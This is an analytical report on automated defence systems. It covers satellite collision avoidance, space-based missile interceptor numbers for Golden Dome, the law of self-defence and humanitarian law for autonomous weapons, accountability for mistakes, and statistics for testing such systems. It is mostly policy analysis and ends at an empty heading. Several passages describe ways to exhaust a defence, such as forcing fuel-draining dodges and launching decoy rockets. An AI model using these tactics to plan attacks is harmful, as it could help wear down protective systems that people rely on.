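Collision avoidance is the best peaceful precedent for satellites that protect themselves. SpaceX told American regulators that its Starlink satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or roughly 800 a day. The satellites plan these moves themselves. Operators usually learn of a possible collision hours or days ahead, so the automation mainly saves labour. An unnecessary move wastes only a little fuel.

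Two satellites on course to collide can remain so even if both manoeuvre, for example if each climbs by one kilometre. Airliners avoid this problem because their collision-avoidance computers exchange signals, so that one climbs while the other descends. Satellite operators have no such common system. In 2021, a SpaceX Starlink satellite was due to pass close to one belonging to a rival company, OneWeb. OneWeb said that SpaceX switched off automatic avoidance on its satellite so that OneWeb could plan a move around it. SpaceX disputed that there had been a near miss. That year, NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would move out of the way and NASA's would normally hold their course.

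Both solutions worked by making one side predictable. Military rivals have a reason to move their satellites unpredictably, because this makes the satellites harder to attack. If two satellites run by secretive operators both had automatic avoidance, each could respond to the other's last move, and neither operator would want to explain its software to the other.

Automatic dodging also gives an attacker a way to drain a satellite's fuel. Suppose a satellite carries enough fuel to change its speed by 200 metres a second, and each emergency dodge uses 5 metres a second of that. A rival that forced one dodge a week by coming close would use up the fuel in 40 weeks. An operator with hours of warning can avoid most of this fuel use by moving early, when a very small change in speed is enough, or by judging that the approach is harmless.

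Lasers, like jamming, give no warning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reports that Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet to dazzle satellites that might watch its mobile missiles, and that China has laser sites too. A satellite can protect its sensor only with an automatic shutter or cut-off, but this leaves it unable to see, which is what the attacker wanted. A minute's gap may not matter for photography but could for missile warning, so warning satellites need overlapping views if they are to close their shutters automatically.

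### Software that combines warning and tracking

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software to combine space and missile warning data, in a project called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. According to Military Times, the software should merge radar, satellite images, live video and intelligence reports, and distinguish objects that fly close together. It must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Each alert will carry a confidence score and can go to an analyst who decides, to a person who supervises, or straight into an automated process.

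A five-second delay would leave a person some time even during a missile launch. The reported request is less exact about accuracy and specifies only "significant" improvements over existing systems. At the 0.1% false alarm rate of the earlier examples, software that examined 10,000 harmless events a day would send analysts about 10 false alerts a day, or about 36,500 for every true alert if a real attack came once in ten years. A buyer who intended to connect the alerts to weapons would need a limit on false alarms as precise as the limit on delay.

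### How many interceptors keep one in range

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). While they burn, the missile is bright and has not yet released its warheads. Afterwards the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and light decoys can travel beside them on the same path because there is no air to slow them. Interceptors in orbit could reach the missile before it releases warheads or decoys. But each interceptor soon moves out of range of any given launch site, so a state needs a great many to keep one within reach.

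Stein and colleagues use a method that two American weapons scientists, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, published in 1990. One of their cases is a hypothetical fast-burning North Korean missile.

1. The missile burns for 100 seconds.
2. The interceptor leaves its satellite 30 seconds after the missile's launch. This "release time" covers detection, tracking and any human decision.
3. The interceptor has 70 seconds left and flies at 4 kilometres a second, so it can reach 280 kilometres in any direction, a circle of about 246,000 square kilometres.
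4. The satellites have to cover the band of the Earth between 42.9 degrees north, the top of North Korea, and 42.9 degrees south. Its area is about 347 million square kilometres.
5. Dividing the band by the circle gives about 1,410 interceptors in orbit for each one in range.

Four missiles launched together would require about 5,600, in line with the study's own result of more than 5,000. The same arithmetic gives the effect of a faster or slower release:

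| Release time | Reach | Interceptors for one in range | Interceptors for four missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 340 km | 960 | 3,800 |
| 30 seconds | 280 km | 1,410 | 5,600 |
| 45 seconds | 220 km | 2,280 | 9,100 |

Giving people 45 seconds to decide instead of 30 requires a fleet about 60% larger. The same 15 seconds would add less than 25% against a missile that burns for three minutes, as most modern solid-fuel missiles do. The method favours the defence because it assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly and never miss.

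Wright calculates the satellites' weight, allowing for acceleration. In one arrangement he examines, 2,000 satellites circle the Earth in 20 orbits, and each has to cover a radius of about 500 kilometres against a missile that burns for three minutes. Sensors need about 30 seconds to detect the missile and 15 more to plot its path. If the interceptor leaves at once, the satellite weighs 855 kilograms. If people take 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor must fly faster and the satellite weighs 2,490 kilograms. Stein and colleagues put the commercial launch price at about $4,200 a kilogram, so launching the extra weight for 2,000 satellites would cost about $14 billion. The larger rockets would add to that cost, and the whole fleet would need replacing about every five years.

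Allowing time for a human decision is therefore expensive but often possible, though some designs leave no time for one. When Wright groups the same 2,000 satellites in fives, a 30-second wait puts some missiles out of reach at the acceleration he assumes. Even an automatic launch would fail in most cases against a missile that burned out in under a minute, which Pentagon studies have considered feasible.

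Waiting also improves the evidence. After 45 seconds the missile has travelled less than 10 kilometres since its detection, and its destination is still unclear. After 75 seconds its first stage has burned out, which helps to identify the type of missile. Wright concludes that firing as early as possible would risk wasting scarce interceptors. Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second release would leave practically no time for a decision and that the interceptors might hit peaceful space launches. More than 250 such launches now take place each year, some with crews, whereas no nuclear-armed intercontinental missile has ever been fired in war.

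The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, estimated the cost of a fleet of 7,800 interceptors that could engage ten missiles at once. If the defence fires twice at each missile, 20 interceptors must be in range, or one in every 390 in orbit. Stein and colleagues' modelling suggests that the office assumed a release time of about 15 seconds. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* cites a Physical Society figure of 40,000 interceptors against ten solid-fuel missiles. The two figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about missiles, interceptors and timing, so a government that quotes the lower one should also explain whether it allows time for a person to decide whether to fire.

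### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered Golden Dome, a planned missile shield over the whole United States, in January 2025. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates that it will cost $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that meets the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* attributes $743 billion of that to the orbiting interceptors. Guetlein replied that the office had not priced what his programme is building, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*.

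He may be right, because the first stage looks much smaller than the original order. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that this stage should deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike aimed at killing American leaders, largely with equipment the Pentagon already owns. The full version is due in 2035. Funding is uncertain even for the early work. According to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026), only about $400 million of the roughly $17.5 billion the Pentagon wants for fiscal year 2027 is in its base budget, and the rest depends on a separate bill.

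Guetlein said in MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* that the programme successfully tested its command system in December 2025 and again in summer 2026. His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that the first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. These tests are evidence that the parts can exchange data, but neither official described a test of whether people could supervise the system during a large attack.

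The orbiting interceptors have to pass four tests, or "gates", before the Pentagon decides whether to buy them. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test* lists them as a design with tested components, a version fit for space, proof that it works there, and proof that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. In August Guetlein expected all the competitors to continue. Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів* cites a later Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other firms from one part of the work after they failed the first phase, and Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly from another. Wright calculated that the satellites Booz Allen had proposed, at 40 to 80 kilograms, were far too light for the job, but the report does not give that as the reason the company was dropped.

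Officials have said that human control will vary with the threat. In September Guetlein said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, wants a network that can respond in milliseconds. No sensor in Wright's account can confirm a missile's path that fast, so that speed could apply only to the computer's part of the response.

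Bharath Gopalaswamy and Daniel Dant, who support Golden Dome, point out that Guetlein did not explain who decides that the threat has accelerated. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026), they also ask which engagements the system would refuse and what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the change. They found that the programme's contracts cover interceptors, satellites and launches, but found no rules for connecting a detection to a shot. They suggest Israel's missile alerts as a model because officials wrote the rules in advance and have rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison supports writing rules early more than it supports automatic firing, because a false siren does little harm compared with a mistaken shot.

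A rule for automatic firing could name the officer who may switch it on, expire after a few hours, and cover only launches from one region. It could also exclude announced space launches. More than 140 states, though not China or North Korea, subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct, under which they give notice of missile and space launches. As of November, the programme had not publicly settled what its rules would be. Colonel Kevin Stonerook, deputy commander of the task force preparing to operate the shield, told Military Times in October that "there's a lot we still have to figure out".

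### China and Russia

China's test in late October 2026 is the first publicly known attempt to shoot down a missile from orbit. *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites three unnamed people who said the satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. Nobody has established whether the projectile hit the missile. Chinese state media had said the satellite was for scientific experiments on the space environment, and China's defence ministry did not respond to questions. Radar data from the tracking company LeoLabs shows the satellite changed altitude several times around then, which fits the account but does not confirm a shot.

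One attempt is a long way from a working defence, since China would also need thousands of interceptors for constant coverage. American officials worry that China could use such weapons against satellites sooner. A weapon that can hit an accelerating missile could probably hit a satellite, whose path is much easier to predict, and China would not need global coverage to do so.

China in 2007 and Russia in 2021 each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile fired from the ground. American officials say Russia is also developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which President Putin has denied. According to Stein and colleagues, such a weapon could disable a whole constellation of satellites, damaging those in its line of sight immediately and others later through radiation.

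A cheaper response would exploit automation directly. Stein and colleagues suggest that China could launch research rockets whose heat resembles that of a missile, so that a defence set to fire very quickly would waste interceptors on them. This trick should work better the faster a system has to fire, because the system has less time to collect data on the target. A person with 30 seconds and a list of announced launches might not be fooled, but could also hesitate over a real missile.

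### Telling an attack from an accident

Satellites fail for many reasons, and their owners usually cannot inspect them to find the cause. In 2019 the communications satellite Intelsat 29e leaked fuel and was lost. Investigators could not decide between a meteoroid impact and a wiring flaw combined with an electrical discharge linked to solar activity. In March 2021 the Chinese satellite Yunhai 1-02 partly broke up. Five months later, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell noticed an entry in the American catalogue of space objects indicating that a piece of a rocket launched in 1996 had hit it. A Chinese system set to respond automatically to such losses would have responded to a collision with debris.

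Several satellite failures at once are harder to put down to chance than a single failure, but they can share a cause other than an attack. Suppose a state has 200 satellites, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. It should expect about four failures a year, but three unrelated failures within the same hour would happen less than once in a million years. Shared causes make such clusters more likely. A solar storm in February 2022 led to the loss of about 40 new SpaceX satellites, and a faulty software update could disable a whole fleet in minutes. An operator would have to rule out these causes before treating a cluster of failures as an attack, which takes data from other satellite owners and from solar observatories.

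An approaching satellite is also hard to interpret because inspection, repair and attack can begin in the same way. In 2020 a satellite from the American company Northrop Grumman docked with another satellite to extend that satellite's life. In 2022 China's SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way. A Space Force spokesperson has since told TWZ that SJ-21, which has a grappling arm, is an example of an interceptor in space. That is a fair description of what SJ-21 could do, but it doesn't show what its operators intend on a particular day.

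Moving a satellite away from an approaching one can help show whether it is being followed. If the other satellite matches two or three changes of orbit, it is probably following deliberately rather than just passing. Moving away uses little fuel if the operator starts early, and slow approaches usually leave time for that. The other satellite may only be there to take photographs, so following alone would be weak grounds for firing on it.

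### The law in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons, so an interceptor that destroys its target by collision is not unlawful merely because it is in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying missile defences in orbit, but it ended after the United States withdrew in 2002. In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance and that the treaty did not cover ground-based weapons. China's recent test gives other countries a further reason to question the proposal.

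Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult others before an activity that it has reason to believe could cause harmful interference with theirs. An automatic defence with seconds to act leaves no time for this, so the duty can have an effect only if states consult when they plan or deploy the system and explain at least which behaviour near their satellites could trigger a response. China did not consult anyone before its 2007 anti-satellite test, which left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit.

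Diplomatic channels have been slow even for collision avoidance. In December 2021 China told the UN that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites, in July and October. China complained that one of the satellites had been manoeuvring continuously, which made its path hard to predict. The United States answered the following month that it had seen no significant risk of collision.

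No treaty sets a distance that satellites must keep from one another. A government may announce a keep-out zone, but because states cannot claim territory in space, others have no general duty to respect it. Distance would also be a poor trigger for an automatic weapon. Two satellites on crossing orbits can approach at 10 kilometres a second, so a harmless one would cross the last 50 kilometres in five seconds, while a satellite approaching at 5 metres a second would take almost three hours. A better rule would use the predicted path and closing speed, and let people decide how to respond to slow approaches.

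Debris from a mistaken shot can endanger every country's satellites. In December 2022, 155 states supported a UN resolution against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the ground, while China and Russia voted against it. The resolution is not binding and does not cover weapons fired from orbit. Hitting a missile while its engines burn leaves less debris in orbit, because the pieces are usually too slow to stay there and fall along the missile's path instead. Wright notes that the warhead would probably survive and could still explode, and Stein and colleagues add that it might land in an allied country that had no say in the decision to intercept.

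Many satellites serve both soldiers and civilians, which makes the civilian harm from an attack hard to estimate in advance. Satellite navigation signals also supply the time to banks, power grids and telephone networks. In February 2022 a Russian cyberattack on Viasat's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's military used, cut off thousands of civilian customers and interrupted remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines. The law of war allows attacks on a shared satellite only if it is a military objective and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. A computer could check a target against a list lawyers had already reviewed, but the list would go out of date whenever a hospital, airline or power company started using a listed satellite.

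## The legal case for a response decided in advance

Every automated response depends on legal judgements made before anyone knows the facts they will apply to, such as lawyers' approval of a list of satellites a month earlier. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a legal adviser applies the ordinary rules, asking in order whether the state may use force at all, whether this particular attack is lawful, and who is responsible if it goes wrong. These questions concern current weapons as well as future ones. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that common definitions of autonomous weapons already cover the close-in guns that most navies use against missiles.

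### When a state may use force

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council takes effective measures. Customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding, also requires force used in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if the state has no peaceful means that would probably stop the attack, and proportionate if it goes no further than defence requires.

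Lawyers disagree about how to measure proportionality. Some compare the damage the response causes with the damage the attack caused. The majority view, which Roscini (2026) prefers in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, compares the response with what it takes to stop the attack. A programmer could easily turn the first test into a rule, such as one rocket back for each rocket received. The second test is much harder to program, because the right number of rockets might be ten if the attack is continuing and none if it is over.

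States and lawyers also disagree about how serious an attack must be to trigger Article 51. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that sending armed bands across a border amounts to an armed attack only if its "scale and effects" match those of an attack by regular forces. Many lawyers conclude that minor uses of force do not meet the threshold. The United States disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as enough. Pedrozo, writing for SPIL Mumbai, argues that a high threshold lets states harass others just below it without fear of a military response.

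The International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) left open whether the mining of one warship could be enough to justify self-defence, but set strict limits on the response. After a mine damaged an American frigate in 1988 without killing anyone, the United States destroyed oil platforms, two Iranian frigates and other vessels. The court judged the operation as a whole and found it disproportionate. It also found that serial numbers linking nearby mines to Iran were not enough to prove who had laid the mine that damaged the American frigate.

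The dispute matters more for striking back than for interception. Many lawyers recognise a right of unit self-defence, under which a ship or battery under fire may protect itself, though they disagree on whether this right comes from Article 51. Lott notes that a warship's crew may take the defensive measures it needs even when the attacker is a private person. A crew may therefore shoot down an incoming missile even if a single missile might be too small to count as an armed attack.

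Whether a state may act before an attack begins is also disputed. Those who accept such action usually require an imminent threat. The classic wording comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who in 1841 required a need for self-defence "leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". That describes a fast sea-skimming missile well, but the right to intercept a missile in flight does not depend on this doctrine, because the attack began when the enemy launched it. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, therefore considers systems that only intercept such weapons indisputably legal.

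A computer would have to predict a launch in order to strike before it. Roscini doubts that enough data exists to do this reliably, because states have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945 and the circumstances varied enormously. Even a good forecast gives only a probability, and an estimate that an attack is 90% likely does not show whether a warning or negotiation would prevent it. Kleczkowska concludes that a person would have to authorise any strike made before a launch.

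### The law on each attack

A state acting in self-defence must still obey international humanitarian law (IHL) each time it fires during an armed conflict. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so calling a system defensive does not exempt it from the rules on attacks. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but they accept that its most basic rules bind every state.

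Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. To put these two rules into practice, attackers must also take precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

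Proportionality means different things under IHL and in self-defence. Under IHL, a commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage for each attack separately. In self-defence, the state must consider its whole response, including damage to the enemy's forces. Suppose a system answers a single drone by destroying 50 unstaffed radar posts in a desert. Each strike may be proportionate under IHL because no civilians are nearby, but the 50 together could go far beyond what was needed to stop the drone. Software that judges each engagement separately would not detect this, so somebody has to limit the total response.

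### Judgements made hours earlier

A commander who activates an automated weapon is also making legal judgements about whatever it later fires at. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), these judgements have to cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits. Government experts at the UN provisionally agreed to similar limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). They adopted a final report by consensus the following September, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026).

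Limits on area and time reinforce each other. Suppose the number of fishing boats entering an area each hour is proportional to its size. Tripling the radius then brings in nine times as many boats, and keeping the system on for 12 hours instead of one raises the total to 108 times the original. A commander who could personally account for every boat in the small area for an hour would have to guess in the larger area over 12 hours.

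A decision to use a weapon can stay sound for longer if the weapon attacks only certain types of target. CAPTOR, which Work describes, was an American mine from 1979 that was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not respond to surface ships, there were no civilian craft at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields would be, so a judgement made weeks earlier could still be sound. The same reasoning applies to a gun that fires only at objects with the speed and path of an anti-ship missile.

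A response decided in advance works poorly for objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. A truck becomes a military objective when it carries rockets and may stop being one after it unloads them, but it would look the same on radar before and after. The ICRC considers general target profiles badly suited to such objects.

The duty to call off an attack when the facts change requires a person who can learn of the change and a way to stop the weapon. Kleczkowska argues that legality depends mainly on how people programmed the system and when they switched it on, and that a human in the final phase can hardly correct earlier mistakes. Roscini insists that a person must remain able to interrupt the system. Kleczkowska's argument fits a gun that engages within seconds, while Roscini's fits a system that stays on all day. If a ceasefire starts at midnight, a battery may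 still intercept a rocket fired at 12:05, but an officer must already have disabled any automatic counter-strike.

### A missile and its launch site

The difference between intercepting and striking back is clearest when one system does both. Suppose a truck parked beside a row of homes launches a rocket at a city 40 kilometres away. The system destroys the rocket in flight, calculates the launch point and automatically fires a guided missile at that point.

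Intercepting a rocket is easy to justify legally. The rocket is an attack already under way, and no diplomatic protest could stop it in time. It is also a military object with nobody aboard. Debris from the interception may fall on civilians, but it usually does less harm than the rocket would, and the operators can take precautions against it beforehand.

Some points favour the strike. A launcher is a military objective, and Roscini explains that a proportionate response should normally stay within the areas from which the attack came. A state may also act to prevent further attacks. JUSTICE quotes a scholar who finds that states have become more willing to accept force against continuing threats from the same source. If the crew is about to fire again, destroying the launcher could be necessary and proportionate.

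However, the system cannot determine whether the crew will fire again. If this was the only rocket, the attack ended with the interception and the strike may be an unlawful reprisal. The launch point also does not reveal who fired, which hardly matters in an open war between two neighbours but matters a great deal if an armed group fired from the territory of a third state. Lawyers disagree on whether Article 51 permits self-defence against such a group. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* identifies the same weakness in automatic counter-hacking, which seems unable to establish whether a state was responsible or how strong the reply should be.

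The homes create a harder problem because the defenders still have duties to the residents, even if the attackers broke the law by putting the launcher there to shield it. Someone has to estimate how many people are inside. A map might list 20 residents when 60 are sheltering there, and the number could change between noon and evening.

The truck may also have gone before the strike lands. If the defence needs 20 seconds to calculate and fire, and its missile averages 600 metres a second, the strike lands nearly a minute and a half after the launch. A crew that drove off after one minute at 10 metres a second would be almost 300 metres away. Suppose the launcher is still there in three cases out of ten, and each strike kills two residents on average. Ten strikes would destroy three launchers and kill 20 residents, or nearly seven for each launcher. A commander who approved the rule expecting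 two civilian deaths per launcher would have misjudged its proportionality.

A successful interception also weakens the case for striking automatically, because the city is safe for the moment. People can use that time to inspect the site with a drone and decide whether to attack, though the delay may let the launcher escape and fire again. An automatic strike would be easier to defend during a barrage, against a fixed launch site in empty desert that lawyers had recently reviewed.

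The Pentagon faced a similar choice with LOCAAS, a flying weapon it developed after the 1991 Gulf War. LOCAAS could search 62 square miles for missile launchers that moved after firing. Work writes that tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches.

### Who answers for a mistake

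A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. This rule applies whether a soldier or a computer chose the moment to fire. Kleczkowska treats a machine's actions as the state's own if they can be attributed to the state, and the UN experts provisionally agreed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". A state that broke the law owes compensation for the damage.

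Victims may still find compensation hard to obtain. In 1992, four years before the settlement over Iran Air flight 655, an American appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by victims' relatives against the government and several companies that had worked on Aegis, because American law bars claims arising from combat.

Individual guilt is harder to establish because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An officer who knowingly sets a system to fire at airliners is as guilty as one who orders each shot. An operator who trusts a faulty display has probably committed no crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to automated systems because a computer cannot commit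 a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander was personally at fault, for example by leaving automatic mode on after the system had fired at an airliner.

Critics call the result an accountability gap. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns that these weapons could erode accountability for violations. *Human Beings and Human Doings* (Jaymanne, 2025) links the gap to the difficulty of holding an individual criminally responsible when the weapon acts autonomously.

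One reply is that people still make the important decisions. In his answer to Human Rights Watch, the American lawyer Schmitt defines full autonomy as the ability to attack without human control, but adds that people are never completely absent from such a system. The US directive on these weapons, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates them to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Another reply is that the gap in accountability is much older than autonomous weapons. The captain of USS Vincennes ordered the shot himself, and no court convicted him.

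These replies are convincing about the state but less convincing about individuals. After an Iranian crew shot down flight PS752, a court in Iran sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison. Many of the victims' families rejected the trial, but there was at least an operator who could be blamed for firing without orders. If a computer had fired, blame might have been spread among an engineer, a procurement official, a planner and the officer who switched it on, none of whom had done enough wrong to be convicted. A state could make it easier to hold individuals responsible by recording who approved each setting and what they knew about the system's faults.

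### Honest mistakes

Criminal law usually excuses people whose honest mistake about the facts means they lacked criminal intent. In 1948, a tribunal at Nuremberg applied similar reasoning to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he wrongly expected a Soviet advance. The tribunal judged his decision by how the situation appeared to him at the time and acquitted him on that charge.

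Whether an honest mistake excuses a state that claims self-defence is less settled. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", with no room for discretion. If courts apply this literally, shooting down an airliner is unlawful even if everyone sincerely took it for a missile. Roscini, who quotes the passage, also writes that a state must decide using all the information reasonably available at the time, which suggests more tolerance for reasonable errors. A sensible compromise would spare the individual from punishment but require the state to compensate the passengers' families, because their loss is the same whether or not the mistake was honest.

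A computer's classification does not fit easily into these rules, because a computer has no honest beliefs. An investigator has to examine what people believed about the system, especially whether they had good reason to expect it to fire only at missiles in that place on that day. In the earlier example with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken engagement is about 10% with 100 friendly tracks and almost 100% with 10,000. A commander who knew that a mistaken engagement was almost certain could not honestly believe that the system would hit no friendly aircraft, even if he was honestly mistaken about which one it would hit.

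Known faults weaken the excuse further. USS Gettysburg's officers had a log of daily IFF failures, which gave them reason to doubt that a missing friendly reply meant a contact was hostile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such warning about the aircraft's IFF, so its mistake is easier to excuse.

Kleczkowska suggests that if a machine's first strike starts a war, only a fatal mistake or an unforeseen collapse of its data supply might excuse the state. "Unforeseen" would need a strict reading, or a state could strengthen its excuse by testing its equipment less. Machine learning could make such claims difficult to check because, as Roscini warns, the opacity of AI systems makes their decisions hard to review. A court can hardly call an error reasonable if nobody can explain it.

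### The reasons states give

Governments usually defend automated systems by citing speed, the protection of people, the targeting of objects, and supervision by an operator.

The need for speed justifies automatic fire only when a person has no time to decide. That is the case with a rocket that will hit a tank in a third of a second, but not with a slow drone that leaves an officer several minutes, or with a launch site after the incoming missile has been destroyed. Because the law requires feasible precautions, a state that could have gained time with an airborne radar may also have to explain why it did not use one.

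Protecting one's own soldiers is a legitimate aim. Schmitt and Thurnher observe in *Out of the loop* that the law of armed conflict has never required a fair fight. Work goes further and claims that automation will also protect civilians. He cites an analysis of Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible, and that people made most of those errors. This shows room for improvement, but not that a machine would have identified the targets correctly. Work also cites gains in accuracy. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, while modern guided weapons miss by tens of feet or less. But greater accuracy does not protect civilians when somebody has chosen the wrong target.

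The argument that the system aims at objects is the strongest of the four when those objects are munitions, but it is weaker for aircraft and boats, which may be crewed. A state that relies on this argument should show that its settings exclude crewed craft, or explain what other evidence the system needs before it fires at one.

The presence of a supervising operator is often the weakest reason to consider an automated response lawful. An operator with too little time to disagree adds almost nothing to the legality of a shot. Work explains that the US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a human in or on the loop. A government could make a better case by publishing, at least in general terms, the limits it sets on targets, area and time. Outsiders could then compare those limits with nearby air routes, shipping lanes and homes.

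## Testing, approval and the rules states have adopted

Published limits on targets, area and time protect people only if the system stays within them, and tests provide the best evidence that it does. In a typical approval process, engineers check the hardware and software, crews try the system in realistic conditions, lawyers review it, and officials decide whether it may enter service. The United States has published unusually detailed rules for these steps, and in 2026 it set out to shorten several of the steps.

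### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a navy flies friendly aircraft past an automatic gun 300 times and the gun never fires at one. If the true chance of a wrong shot is *p* on each pass, and the passes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

At *p* = 1%, this is about 5%. The navy can therefore be 95% confident that the gun would fire on fewer than about one friendly aircraft in 100, but the test doesn't support a stronger claim. In general, after a long run of trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials.

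A limit of 1% is far too high for crowded airspace. A system with the 0.1% false alarm rate of the earlier examples would complete this test without a failure about three times in four. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a false alarm, and ruling out the rate at which Patriot shot down coalition flights in 2003 would take about 60,000. Live shots at missiles are scarcer because each one uses up a costly target. After ten hits in ten shots, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

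The passes also have to be independent. If the same jet flies all 300 in one afternoon with the same working transponder, the test is much closer to one trial than to 300.

Testers can learn more from 300 trials by creating dangerous conditions on purpose. If the aircraft's IFF fails on 1% of flights, an ordinary sample of 300 would include only about three failures. If testers instead switch the IFF off in all 300 trials and the gun never fires, the rate of wrong shots with the IFF off is below about 1%. IFF failures would then lead to wrong shots on at most 0.01% of all flights. Reaching the same limit with ordinary flights would take 30,000 of them.

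This method works only for faults testers think of. Few test plans would have combined a change of watch, a landing helicopter, a faulty radar aircraft and a failing IFF system, as happened on USS Gettysburg. Simulation lets testers try thousands of combinations cheaply, but a simulated radar makes only the errors its programmers put in.

### Why updates need new tests

Test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. The main US policy on these weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), therefore requires new tests after a change to check that critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for new "operating states" (conditions the system can be in). If a change affects how the system moves between states, they may have to retest the whole system.

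The American fighter that Patriot shot down in April 2003 illustrates the reason. In Hawley's account, an order to make the launchers ready would have been harmless in one mode but caused a launch in another, so testing each setting alone would have missed the danger. Ten two-position switches have 1,024 possible combinations, and any of the ten switches can be flipped from each combination, which makes 10,240 possible single flips. An update that adds an eleventh switch doubles the number of combinations and more than doubles the number of single flips.

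Learned components make it harder to reuse old test results. Changing the speed limit in a fixed rule leaves the altitude limit as it was, but retraining a classifier adjusts many internal numbers at once, so the new version may misidentify an aircraft that the old one identified correctly. Testers have to run the old cases again and add cases that were not used in training. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets the directive as requiring new testing whenever machine learning changes a system's operating state.

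The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the AI quickly to correct unwanted behaviour. Quick reprogramming can conflict with thorough testing. If an enemy changes its drones every month and a full test takes six weeks, each version of the software will be out of date before its test ends. In that case, a military could let a partly tested version recommend shots but not fire by itself.

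AI increasingly writes the updates too. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which AI models they used. A reviewer who reads the code may still miss a change in how two settings interact, so this rule cannot replace testing.

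### Fewer independent testers

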